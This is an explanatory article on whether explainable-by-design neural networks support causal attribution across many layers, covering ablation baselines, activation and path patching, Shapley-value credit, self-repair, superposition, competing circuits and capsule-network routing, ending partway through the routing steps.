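# Can neural networks built to be explainable support causal attribution through many layers?

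## What causal responsibility means inside a layered network

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. A training procedure tunes the weights on examples until most of the function's outputs are right. An image classifier, for instance, takes the brightness of each pixel and outputs a score for each thing the image might show. Deep networks compute their outputs in many stages, called layers, and each layer works on the numbers the previous layer produced.

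Causal attribution is the attempt to identify which inputs or internal parts of a network are responsible for a given output. A part contributed to an output to the extent that altering that part changes the output. Most work of this kind starts with networks trained without explainability in mind. Some researchers instead constrain the network beforehand so that its parts have known roles. They hope these roles will let people identify which parts are responsible for an output. How well this works in a network of many layers is an open question, and the answer depends a good deal on what "responsible" means.

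### A chain of functions

Written out, a network with L layers is

f(x) = f_L(… f_2(f_1(x)) …)

Here x is the input, f_1 is the first layer, and each later function takes the previous one's output as its input, which is called function composition. *Causal Analysis for Robust Interpretability of Neural Networks* (Ahmad, Bereux and colleagues, 2023) uses LeNet, a small classifier of handwritten digits, as its running example. LeNet's first layer passes six small filters over the image. Its last hidden layer (hidden layers are those between input and output) has 84 units, or neurons, and its output is ten scores, one per digit. Each of those neurons holds one number, its activation, which differs from image to image.

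Composing layers makes a network's weights harder to interpret. The first-layer filters of an image classifier can be displayed as small pictures because they multiply pixels directly. *A Survey on Understanding, Visualizations, and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks* (Shahroudnejad, 2021) describes these pictures as showing edges at various angles and pairs of opposed colours. The next layer combines these into corners and curves, and later layers respond to more complete shapes. But even the second layer's weights are hard to make sense of when displayed the same way, because they multiply the first layer's outputs rather than pixels.

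In another sense, the causal record is complete, because anyone with the weights and an image can replay every multiplication that led to the output "3", change any number along the way, and compute exactly what follows. It is a poor explanation, though, because the record of one output can run through every weight, and even GPT-2 small, a modest language model from 2019, has 124 million of them. Rudin (2018) writes in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that a person can handle seven things at once, give or take two. An explanation that short leaves out nearly all of the record, and it can be wrong if it leaves out the parts that mattered.

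### The network as a causal model

Researchers often describe cause and effect with structural causal models, which list variables, give each one a function that computes it from its direct causes, and allow for unmodelled outside influences. Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019) observe in *Neural Network Attributions* that a neural network already has this form. The neurons are the variables, the layer functions are the mechanisms that compute them, and causation runs from each layer to the next. The architecture therefore fixes the direction of causation, which is the hard part to establish in most sciences.

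An intervention sets one variable to a chosen value and lets the rest of the model run as usual. The notation do(x_i = α) means setting neuron i to α. This differs from selecting the images on which neuron i happens to equal α, since those images will probably resemble each other in other ways too.

For a neuron that can only be on or off, the average causal effect on an output y is E[y | do(x = 1)] − E[y | do(x = 0)], where E stands for an average over inputs. Neurons usually take a continuous range of values, so Chattopadhyay and colleagues compare each value with a baseline:

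ACE(x_i = α) = E[y | do(x_i = α)] − baseline(x_i)

Their baseline is the average of the first term over the range of x_i, with every value equally likely. Suppose a network computes y = a × b, where a ranges evenly from 0 to 4 and b averages 10. Setting a to 3 gives an expected output of 30. The baseline is 20, because a averages 2. So the average causal effect of a = 3 is 10, regardless of b's value in a particular input.

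Chattopadhyay and colleagues consider that constancy an advantage. Integrated Gradients, a popular method that adds up the output's sensitivity along a line from a reference input to the actual one, attributes about 3.5 to a when b is 5 and about 51 when b is 100, although a equals 3 both times. One could defend the varying numbers, because a change in a moves the product more when b is large, and a person asking about one input may want to know that. The averaged figure describes the network over a population of inputs.

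Chattopadhyay and colleagues' definition also covers only input neurons. They substitute each layer's function into the next until the hidden neurons disappear, leaving a single function from input to output. This is legitimate, but it discards the intermediate computation. Attribution through layers requires the same formula with a hidden neuron's activation in place of x_i, so that intervening on the activation leaves everything upstream unchanged while everything downstream responds.

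### What to put in place of a removed part

Ablation means removing part of a network to see how the output changes. A number still has to go in that part's place, and each kind of ablation uses a different one. Zero ablation uses zero, mean ablation uses the part's average over a reference set of inputs, and resample ablation uses the part's value on another input, drawn at random. Any activation is the sum of its average and its deviation from that average on the present input. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits activations this way for attention heads, the components of a language model that carry information from one word to another. Zero ablation removes both the average and the deviation, while mean ablation removes only the deviation.

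Activation patching is more targeted because the researcher chooses the input that supplies the replacement activation. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the method as three runs. The researcher runs a language model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores the activations, runs it on "The Colosseum is in", then repeats the Colosseum run with one component's activation replaced by the stored one. If the answer changes to "Paris", that component carries information that distinguishes the two sentences.

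Activation patching swaps activations between runs on two sentences, and the choice of sentences determines which components it can find. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that a swap between an English sentence about the Colosseum and its Italian translation locates the components that process the language, while a swap with a sentence about the Louvre locates those that process the landmark. The direction of the swap also matters. Copying activations from an intact run into a corrupted one shows which components are sufficient to restore the answer, while copying the other way shows which are necessary for it. If the output needs both A and B, restoring A alone won't restore the answer, but corrupting A alone will break it.

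A neuron's measured contribution depends on the value used to replace its activation. Suppose a neuron in LeNet's last hidden layer has an activation of 12 on some image and an average activation of 10. Suppose also that the score for "3" is three times the amount by which the activation exceeds 8, or 0 if it doesn't exceed 8. The score is then 12. Replacing the activation with zero lowers the score to 0, replacing it with the mean lowers it to 6, and replacing it with a value of 9 from another image lowers it to 3. The neuron's contribution, measured as the drop in score, is therefore 12, 6 or 9, and each figure is correct for its baseline.

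Measured differences in real networks are at least as large. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) point out that replacing a component's value deletes the information it carried about the input and may also feed later layers false or incoherent information, which they call spoofing. To limit spoofing, they search for the constant that damages the model's performance least. They tested this on GPT-2 small using indirect object identification, in which Mary gives something to John and the model must supply John's name. For the median component, their best constant caused 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. None of these constants carries any information about the input, so the extra damage under zero and mean ablation comes entirely from the choice of replacement.

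Setting an activation to zero is an arbitrary choice, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes, but it is not always the most damaging one. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that, in image classifiers trained on small colour photographs, replacing activations with zero did significantly less damage than replacing them with their means. The method of corruption also matters for patching. Researchers can corrupt a sentence about a landmark by adding random noise to the landmark's name or by swapping in another landmark. When Zhang and Nanda looked for the layers where a larger version of GPT-2 recalls facts, noise produced a peak two to five times as high as the swap did.

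Even when a network's program is known, there may be no single right baseline for ablation. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) examines a tiny network compiled from a known program. At each position in a text, the program computes the fraction of characters so far that are the letter x. One connection in the network carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every text. Zero ablation removes that information, so the connection appears necessary, while resample ablation replaces it with an identical copy, so the connection appears unnecessary. Whether the connection belongs in the explanation depends on whether the researcher counts working out positions as part of the task.

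Other errors come from bugs in code rather than from judgement. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited existing code for switching off attention heads in GPT-2 small. The code set values to zero after the network had mixed the heads' outputs, so it removed a slice of their combined output rather than one head's output. The corrected version gave effects almost uncorrelated with the faulty ones (r = 0.057), and the two versions' lists of the five most important heads shared no heads.

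An ablation may also lower accuracy simply because that spot in the network is fragile. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, tested this on MambaVision, an image classifier that combines attention with layers that scan the image in sequence. They compared each mean ablation with a control, which made a change of the same size in the same place but shuffled it so that it bore no relation to what the block had computed. In the smallest model, the real and shuffled ablations lowered accuracy by nearly the same amount, with an average difference somewhere between −0.044 and +0.016 percentage points. In DeiT-Small, a classifier built on attention alone, the real ablations lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than their controls. Ablating a single MambaVision block does little damage anyway (0.34 points on average in the smallest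 model), so the test has less of an effect to detect there. Still, without the control, a reader would have attributed all of that damage to the loss of the block's contribution.

### Effects along one path

Changing an early neuron alters everything downstream that depends on it. The resulting change in the output is the neuron's total effect, which can hide larger effects that partly cancel. Suppose neuron A adds twice its value to an output score and also feeds neuron B, which subtracts 1.5 times A's value from the same score. Raising A by 1 adds 2 through the direct path and subtracts 1.5 through B, so the score rises by 0.5. Someone who measures only the total effect will think A hardly matters.

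In path patching, the researcher sends the altered value to one chosen target and gives every other component the original. In one such test, *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) replaced the outputs of a group of first-layer heads with their means, recorded the resulting output of one second-layer head, and inserted only that output into an otherwise normal run. Any change in the final output had therefore travelled through that second-layer head. Ordinary patching gives the same result whether A affects C only through B, or A affects C directly while B boosts or dampens the signal. Heimersheim and Nanda use path patching to tell these cases apart.

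Ahmad and colleagues intervene on the connections between neurons. For each neuron, they remove or weaken the outgoing weights and define the treatment effect as the output with the altered weights minus the output with the original ones. In LeNet, they start from the score for one digit and test every neuron in the last hidden layer. Neurons whose removal significantly lowers the score become the targets for the layer before, and so on back to the input. From the second step on, the effects reach the output only through later neurons. The resulting graphs were stable. Over 1,000 runs with the weights weakened by varying amounts, 98% to 100% of the important neurons turned up every time. But every intervention pushed the weights towards zero, so a different baseline might have picked out different neurons. Testing every complete route from input to output is also impractical because, as Miller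 and colleagues note, the number of routes grows exponentially with the number of layers.

### Information that is present and information that is used

A common way to study a hidden layer is to train a small classifier on its activations and see what it can predict from them. If the classifier can predict how far a digit slants from the activations of LeNet's hidden layer, then the slant is decodable there. LeNet still may not use the slant, because the next layer may give it no weight.

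Chattopadhyay and colleagues found the same gap at the input. They trained a small network on long sequences of numbers in which only the first three determined the right label. Integrated Gradients credited all three, but their own causal measure gave the third number no credit, which looked like a mistake. They then replaced each of the three numbers with noise and counted how many predictions changed over a million sequences. Replacing the first number changed 1,956 predictions, replacing the second changed 9, and replacing the third changed none. Although the third number was informative about the label, the network had learned to predict the label without it, so Integrated Gradients was wrong to credit it.

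A component can look responsible for a model's output even when removing it has no measurable effect. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) examines a model of gene activity in cells, in which some attention heads rank highly as carriers of known relations between genes. The paper reports that zeroing the top five of these "regulatory" heads had no effect on the model's score, and neither did removing other processing in the same layers. Removing that kind of processing in a randomly chosen layer did lower the score, but only by 0.005. This null result is not conclusive, because later layers sometimes make up for a missing part, a self-repair that *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes in language models. But it does shift the burden of proof to anyone who says that the heads matter.

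Huang ranks evidence from weakest to strongest: correlation, decodability, an effect under intervention, an effect specific to the task, and an account of the mechanism. The ranking is useful because researchers often make claims that require stronger evidence than they have. In Huang's study of GPT-2 small, five heads chosen for their role in copying a word sequence had a clearly larger effect under intervention than randomly chosen heads on fresh data. Evidence that this effect was specific to copying was weak (p = 0.078) and became weaker in a larger rerun (p = 0.274), so Huang claims only the intervention effect.

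### Faithfulness, after the fact and by design

An explanation is faithful if it correctly predicts what interventions on the network do. Matching the network's outputs is not enough. Rudin gives the example of a model that uses age and criminal history, which both correlate with race in the data, to predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. A second model could reproduce most of its predictions with a rule about race. The rule would still be a false description of the first model, because changing only the race entry would not change the first model's prediction.

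Researchers who study language models usually apply the test to a circuit, a subset of the model's parts and connections that is supposed to be enough for some behaviour. They ablate everything outside the circuit and check how much of the behaviour remains. The best-known circuit handles the task with Mary and John, and in its original evaluation it recovered 87% of the full model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. Miller and colleagues repeated the evaluation but ablated connections instead of whole components, matching the circuit's original specification, and the median score was well above 100%. It is therefore hard to interpret a faithfulness score without knowing the ablation method.

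The discussion so far concerns post hoc explanation, which researchers apply to a network already trained for performance alone. Shahroudnejad contrasts this with explainability by design, in which the architecture or the training makes the network's parts understandable from the outset. Rudin, who makes the best-known case for explainability by design, argues that a post hoc explanation cannot be completely faithful, because it would then equal the original model and make that model unnecessary. She argues that a model people can follow directly supplies its own explanation, and that using one often does not reduce accuracy, at least for data with meaningful features.

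Rudin's evidence is strongest for tables of such features. A commercial score that American courts use for bail and parole draws on more than 130 factors, and she reports that three rules about age and past crimes predict rearrest equally well. She grants that interpretability is much harder to define for images. Her point about fidelity also applies most directly to a second model that imitates the first. Ablation and patching work on the original network, although any summary of the results still leaves things out. A network designed to be explainable still has to be tested, because an engineer's label for a neuron, such as "stripes", is a hypothesis about what the neuron does, and later layers may use it for something else.

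Four questions follow for any network whose builders promise causal attribution.

1. What are the units, and do they mean what their labels say? They may be neurons, groups of neurons, whole sub-networks or layers of concepts that people have named, and each can carry information that its name does not cover.
2. How many layers does the account cross without an opaque step? A readable last layer explains the output in terms of its own inputs. If an ordinary deep network computes those inputs, the explanation stops there.
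3. Do interventions confirm the account? The answer has to include the replacement value and the control, and whether the test covered total effects or a single path.
4. What does the design cost in capability and compute? A constraint that makes a small model legible is of limited use if nobody can afford it, or if the model can no longer do the work, at the size people want to deploy.

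## Why attribution gets harder as layers are added

The difficulty appears even in a very small network with two inputs, x1 and x2. Two neurons, a and b, each copy x1. A third neuron computes m = max(a, b), and the output is y = m × x2. When both inputs are 1, a, b, m and y are all 1.

Removing a part here means setting it to zero. If a is removed, b keeps m at 1, so y stays at 1. The same happens if only b is removed. Removing both makes y fall to 0, as does removing x2. Someone who removes one part at a time will conclude that a and b contribute nothing, although y falls to 0 unless at least one of them is present.

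### Dividing the credit

The Shapley value comes from the theory of cooperative games, where it divides a joint cost or payoff among the players. It avoids the mistake above by testing parts in groups. Let v(S) be the output when the parts in group S keep their values and all the others are zero. With n parts in total and |S| parts in the group, the formula that Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, give for part i is

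s_i = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every group S that leaves out i. The same number comes from a simpler procedure. Start with every part at zero, restore the parts one at a time in a random order, and credit each part with the change in output when it returns. The Shapley value is the average credit over all orders.

The parts a, b and x2 can return in six orders. If x2 returns first, the output stays at 0 until a or b returns, and whichever returns next gets the credit. This happens in two orders, so a and b each get the credit once. In the other four, a copy of x1 is already in place when x2 returns, so x2 gets the credit. The Shapley values are therefore 1/6 for a, 1/6 for b and 2/3 for x2.

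We can also do the same calculation one layer at a time. The last step multiplies m by x2, and neither contributes anything without the other, so each gets 1/2. In the layer before, a and b are interchangeable, so they split m's half and get 1/4 each. The network and the input are the same as before, but a's share has risen from 1/6 to 1/4 and x2's has fallen from 2/3 to 1/2.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) introduced Deep SHAP, which computes Shapley values for small components of a network and chains them together. Sundararajan and Najmi object that it can give different attributions for networks that compute the same function. Their example is the product x1 × x2 × x3, with every input at 1. Calculating Shapley values for the whole product at once gives each input 1/3. If the network multiplies the first two inputs and then multiplies the result by the third,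 the layered calculation gives 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. If it starts with the last two, the shares become 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4.

Researchers accept this problem because the exact calculation takes so much computation. It needs v(S) for every possible group, and the 84 neurons in LeNet's last hidden layer form 2^84 groups. Working layer by layer is fast, and the shares still add up. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) extends the approach to chains of separate models and guarantees the right total at every layer. But 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/2 and 1/6 + 1/6 + 2/3 both equal 1, so checking the total doesn't reveal that the shares differ.

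The two calculations would agree in a network whose layers only compute weighted sums, because each part would add the same amount whichever other parts were present. But a stack of such layers can't compute anything that a single one couldn't. Deep networks need interactions between parts to do more, and those interactions cause the disagreement.

In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern score each cause separately instead of dividing a total. A cause's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on that cause. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each voter's degree is 1/6. In the toy network, y depends on a once b is removed, so k is 1 and a's degree is 1/2, as is b's. The output already depends on x2, so k is 0 and x2's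 degree is 1.

| Part | Drop in y when removed alone | Shapley value, all at once | Shapley value, layer by layer | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| b | 0 | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| x2 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1 |

The degrees add up to 2, so they aren't shares of a whole. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) says their advantage is that they can be compared across models, but points out that they ignore whether a player belongs to more than one responsible group. In its example, players 1 and 3 are jointly responsible for an outcome, and so are players 2 and 3. All three have a degree of 1/2, even though player 3 belongs to both pairs. A value based on the Shapley value takes every such group into account.

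None of these columns is uniquely correct, so a claim that neuron a is "25% responsible" means little unless the researcher names the measure and the parts it divides credit among.

### The number of paths

Most current language models are transformers, which are stacks of blocks. Each block has two sublayers, a set of attention heads and an MLP that processes each word position separately. Each sublayer adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream, so a signal can either go through a sublayer or skip it. *Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) counts the resulting paths for image classifiers with the same kind of skip connection. A network with n skippable parts has 2^n paths from input to output, and deleting one part halves that number.

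A transformer with 32 blocks has 64 sublayers and therefore 2^64 paths, or about 18 billion billion. Testing all of them at a billion per second would take more than 580 years. This count is for whole sublayers, and it would be far larger if it included paths through individual heads or neurons.

The short paths may matter most. *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016) found that in a 110-layer image classifier, most of the gradient, the signal used to adjust the weights during training, came from paths only 10 to 34 layers deep. This only partly simplifies attribution, because a path that matters little for training could still matter for a particular output, and there are many short paths. In the 64-sublayer transformer, 43,745 paths go through three sublayers or fewer, and about 151 billion go through exactly ten.

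Researchers also can't treat each path's contribution as a separate amount and add them up. In the toy network, the paths through a and b each deliver 1 to m on their own, but together they still deliver 1.

A designer can directly reduce the number of paths by changing the architecture. Removing the skip connections would leave a single path at the level of sublayers, but engineers rely on skip connections to train very deep networks, and the network would still have many paths at the level of neurons. Cutting most of the connections between neurons, or sending everything through a narrow layer, is more promising, but neither removes the interactions between the remaining paths.

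### Self-repair

In the toy network, b's output does not depend on a. Suppose instead that b computes x1 − a. With a in place, b is 0. Removing a raises b to 1 and leaves y at 1, so a's total effect is zero. Removing a while holding b at 0, its value in the intact network, measures a's direct effect. In that case, y falls from 1 to 0.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared the total and direct effects of layers in a 32-layer language model with 7 billion weights. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and tracked the score of the model's preferred next word. For the direct effect, they converted each layer's output straight into word scores. For the total effect, they used resample ablation and let the later layers respond. The total effect was smaller than the direct effect for most prompts and layers,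 though one would expect it to be at least as large because removing a layer can also disrupt the layers after it.

The later layers compensated in two ways. When the researchers removed one layer's attention heads, another attention layer a little further on often gave the answer more support. Some late MLPs, which normally push the leading answer's score down, also pushed less hard. The compensation followed the lost contribution most closely at layer 23, where that contribution explained 92% of the variance in how later layers changed. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score, so an ablation there would reveal only about 30% of the layer's direct contribution. DeepMind had trained this model without dropout, a technique that switches off parts of a network at random during training and that earlier researchers had suspected of causing such compensation.

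McGrath and colleagues ask whether the layer that did the work is responsible, or the parts that would have replaced it. Chockler and Halpern discuss a similar case, in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's gets there first. Billy's would have broken the bottle otherwise, but they give Suzy a degree of responsibility of 1/2 and Billy 0. Suzy's degree is 1/2 on the assumption that Billy's throw cannot miss. If a researcher holds a network's backup parts at their original values, this amounts to making Billy miss, which raises Suzy's degree to 1. The direct effect measures what a part did in the intact network, while the total effect measures what would happen without it.

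Rushing and Nanda (2024) later found self-repair at a finer scale. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, they removed single attention heads from models of several families and sizes, using ordinary text from the models' training data. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the right word's score but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, they count the other 0.3 as self-repair. They found self-repair for many heads in later layers, but the amount varied greatly from one word to the next, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

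Part of the effect arises because these models divide the residual stream by a measure of its overall size before computing word scores. A head whose output points in a similar direction to the rest of the stream makes the stream larger, so removing the head shrinks the divisor and gives every other contribution more weight. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling may account for 30% of the self-repair of direct effects. It occurs even when no other component comes after the head.

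Other research attributes some self-repair to components that suppress answers. *Copy Suppression* (2023) studied GPT-2 small on the Mary and John task. Three heads copy the right name to the output, and two later heads suppress names the model is already predicting. When the copying heads are removed, the two later heads have less to suppress, which accounts for 39% of the self-repair. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten heads from the larger GPT-2 XL and measured 0.97 units of repair in the score margin, of which 0.51 came from remaining components that increased their support for the answer. It also found compensation in a different model after storing some heads' weights less precisely, so compensation doesn't require deleting heads.

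Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing switches on when a part disappears. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false and found one or two neurons per model that carried just over half of the effect on the answer. They then varied the signal in those neurons by degrees. Call the signal λ, with 1 for its normal strength, 0 for no signal and −1 for the signal of the opposite answer. A later component's contribution followed a straight line:

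E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the component contributes without the signal, and γ is its fixed response to the signal. Suppose own is 1 and γ is −3. In the intact model, the component contributes −2, which works against the answer. When the signal is removed, it contributes 1. The component follows the same rule in both cases, even though it appears to be compensating for the missing signal.

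Of the 81 components the researchers tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and in 52 of those the slope opposed the signal. Lines fitted to three signal strengths also predicted the responses at two others reasonably well. If the result holds more widely, researchers could estimate γ and use it to correct for self-repair. So far it covers one task and the GPT-2 small circuit, where seven of ten heads fitted the pattern. The researchers selected the components for their connection to words about truth, and the lines held only between λ = −1 and 1. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked, far below Rushing and Nanda's figure, though the two studies looked at different tasks and different parts of the model.

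Layers also cancel part of what earlier layers add, even when no component has been removed. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, each layer's contribution tended to point partly against the previous layer's. Doubling a layer's contribution made the next layer oppose it more strongly. A feature found in one layer's output may therefore be largely gone one layer later.

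Self-repair also occurs outside language models. Kousar and Zia removed pairs and groups of blocks in MambaVision and found that the model's compensation depended on what the blocks had computed, not on the size of the disturbance.

An architecture can limit self-repair by limiting what each component reads. A later component can make up for a missing value only if it has access to something related to it. In a transformer, every sublayer reads the whole residual stream, so nearly every later component has that access. A network that computes each quantity once and passes it only to specified components would leave much less room for this kind of repair. It would also be more fragile, and training might still recreate the redundancy inside the parts the designer leaves unconstrained.

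### More features than neurons

Attribution to a neuron is most useful when the neuron stands for one thing. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature across several of them. Two neurons can hold three features if each feature has its own direction in the plane of their activations:

- feature A: (1, 0)
- feature B: (−0.5, 0.87)
- feature C: (−0.5, −0.87)

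Three features, A, B and C, share two neurons, and their directions are 120 degrees apart. To read a feature, the next layer multiplies the activations by that feature's direction, adds the results and sets a negative sum to zero. If only B is present, the reading for B is 1 and the readings for A and C are −0.5, which become 0, so all three readings are correct.

The arrangement depends on features rarely appearing together. If A and B are both present, each reads as 0.5 instead of 1. If all three are present, the activations cancel to (0, 0) and all the information is lost. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, similarly describes a toy model in which a network can represent more features when they are rarer.

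Ablating a neuron in this arrangement produces confusing results. If B is present, setting the second neuron to zero leaves (−0.5, 0). The reading for B drops from 1 to 0.25, and the reading for C rises from 0 to 0.25, although C was never in the input. Setting the first neuron to zero instead lowers B's reading to 0.75, and would erase A completely if A were present. These results can't be explained by giving each neuron its own role, because the meaningful units are directions in the space of both neurons. In a deep network, the next layer may mix those directions again.

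The toy model comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022), which also gives a reason to expect superposition in practice. Large language models store information about so many minor public figures that they probably represent more people than they have neurons. Making the model bigger may not solve this, because even an arbitrarily large model can have a large fraction of its features in superposition.

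In principle, the problem could be solved by giving every feature its own neuron, or at least by preventing features from sharing neurons. The network would then lose the benefit of superposition, which lets it represent more features than it has neurons. According to the review, neurons with a single meaning have proved difficult to engineer and may remain impractical until much more computing power is available. Two partial remedies are to reserve one layer for named concepts and to train the network with nearly all its weights at zero.

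### Several explanations that all fit

The toy network contains three circuits that give the right output on the input (1, 1). One uses only a, one uses only b, and one uses both. The first two are equally small, so simplicity is no reason to prefer one over the other.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such ties systematically. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to run every possible circuit in it on its own, and 85 of them reproduced XOR perfectly. They then assigned a logic gate, such as AND or OR, to each neuron in a circuit and checked whether the neuron's activations were consistent with that gate. These circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent assignments each, for a total of 45,543 explanations of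 the network.

They also searched in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that could stand for each algorithm's intermediate steps. They tested each match by intervention. To pass, changing a step in the algorithm and changing the matching neurons had to alter the two outputs in the same way. They found 159 matches that passed perfectly, including matches for both algorithms. So even a perfect score under intervention does not show that a network runs one algorithm rather than the other.

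Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median count rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but adding more than about four gates didn't reduce it further. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that these networks are very different from language models, where nobody can list every circuit.

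There is some evidence from language models that the same behavior can have more than one causal explanation. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves, under certain assumptions, that one task can have several faithful circuits with little overlap. It traces this to superposition, because there are so many possible sets of connections that some different sets add up to nearly the same result. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) took groups of neurons that a researcher might report as the cause of an answer and tested every subset. Alternatives were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.

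Attribution results also depend on how finely researchers divide the network. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* extracted circuits for six tasks in five models. Circuits made of whole attention heads and MLPs were largely consistent each time, but removing another task's circuit hurt performance on a task about as much as removing the task's own. Circuits made of single neurons were more specific to their task but less consistent.

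Sometimes a network's behavior has several correct explanations. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that models sometimes run several imperfect copies of an algorithm side by side. In the toy network, "a or b" is a complete and correct answer, and reporting only a is a mistake. Méloux and colleagues also consider the practical view that an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control the network. That may be enough for fixing a fault, but it is less satisfactory for identifying which part caused an output, since two explanations can pass every test and name different parts.

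A designer can rule out some competing explanations in advance by deciding which variable each part computes and which parts feed it. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (Tull, Lorenz and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical framework for such models, in which the parts have meanings and an explanation follows how they fit together. It leaves open how to learn the structure from data. A fixed structure also specifies only how the parts relate to each other. A part that is itself an ordinary network can have as many competing explanations inside as Méloux and colleagues found.

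### Errors that build up

Suppose researchers describe each layer of a network separately, and each description is right for 95% of inputs. If one wrong description makes the whole account wrong, and the errors are independent, the account is right for about 54% of inputs after 12 layers (0.95^12) and 19% after 32 (0.95^32). These figures are illustrative and weren't measured on any network.

Real errors are unlikely to be independent. When each layer's description is right for 95% of inputs, the accuracy of the full account depends on how the errors overlap. If every description fails on the same unusual inputs, the full account is also right for 95% of inputs, however many layers there are. If no two descriptions fail on the same input, an account of 12 layers is right for only 40%, which is worse than if the errors were independent. The accuracy of the full account therefore remains uncertain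 until it is tested directly, even if the accuracy of each layer's description is known.

Errors may also disappear before they reach the output. Patrawala and colleagues calculated how a layer responds to small changes in its input. Where neighbouring layers opposed each other, the next layer almost completely cancelled changes in some directions and amplified changes in others by about half. It would shrink or amplify errors in those directions in the same way. A threshold can also remove an error. In the toy network, someone who thinks that a is 0.8 when it is really 1 still predicts m correctly, because b is 1.

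An architecture can help most directly by using layers simple enough to describe exactly. Such a layer adds no error of its own, although it can still pass on errors from earlier layers. If 20 of the 32 layers could be described exactly, the illustrative figure would rise from 0.19 to 0.54, because only 12 layers would need approximate descriptions.

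## Capsule networks and routing by agreement

An ordinary layer applies the same connection strengths to every image. A capsule network groups its neurons into small bundles called capsules and recalculates some of its connection strengths for each image. Its designers want those strengths to link parts to wholes, such as a nose and a mouth to a face. If they did so reliably, one could explain an output by following the strongest links back through the layers, without a separate analysis after training.

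*Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* (Sabour, Frosst and Hinton, 2017) introduced the version of capsule networks that most later research builds on. Its network classifies handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images. An ordinary convolutional layer with 256 filters feeds 1,152 "primary" capsules of eight neurons each, and these feed ten digit capsules of 16 neurons each.

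### Length and direction

A capsule outputs a vector, a list of numbers that can be pictured as an arrow. The arrow's length is always below 1 and represents the probability that a particular thing is present. Its direction represents the thing's pose (position, size and orientation) and other properties such as texture. For example, if a nose capsule has two neurons, the outputs (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.9) both have a length of 0.9, so a nose is equally likely in both cases, but the pose differs. If the nose in a picture tilts, the arrow should turn without getting shorter.

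This format suits the relation between a part and a whole. A nose sits in the same place on a face whichever way the face is turned, so one fixed matrix can convert the nose's pose into the pose of the face. Sabour and colleagues expected networks built this way to cope better with unfamiliar viewpoints. The format relies on the assumption that each location contains at most one thing of a given type, since one vector can't describe two noses.

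"Dynamic Routing Between Capsules" tested what the 16 numbers in a digit capsule represent by changing one number at a time, by up to 0.25, and redrawing the image with a decoder, a second network trained to reconstruct the image from the capsule's vector. One of the 16 numbers almost always controlled the digit's width, while others changed a detail such as the size of the loop in a 6. This intervention measures the effect on the redrawn image, not on the classification, which depends only on which digit capsule's vector is longest.

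### Routing step by step

Routing determines how much each capsule i in one layer contributes to each capsule j in the next. It has five steps:

1. **Predict.** Capsule i multiplies its output u_i by a learned matrix to predict the output of capsule j: û_j|i = W_ij u_i. *Learning with Capsules* (2022), a survey, calls this step voting.
2. **Couple.** Each pair of capsules has a score b_ij, which starts at 0. A softmax turns the scores into coupling coefficients: c_ij = exp(b_ij) / Σ_k exp(b_ik). The couplings from one lower capsule to all its possible parents add up to 1.
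3. **Add.** Capsule j adds up the weighted predictions: s_j = Σ_i c_ij û_j|i.
4. **Squash.** A formula shortens the total without turning it: v_j = [|s_j|² / (1 + |s_j|²)] × s_j / |s_j|. A total of length 3 becomes 0.9, and a total of length 0.1 becomes about 0.01.
5. **Compare.** The score b_ij rises by the product û_j|i · v_j, which is large when the prediction points the same way as the result.

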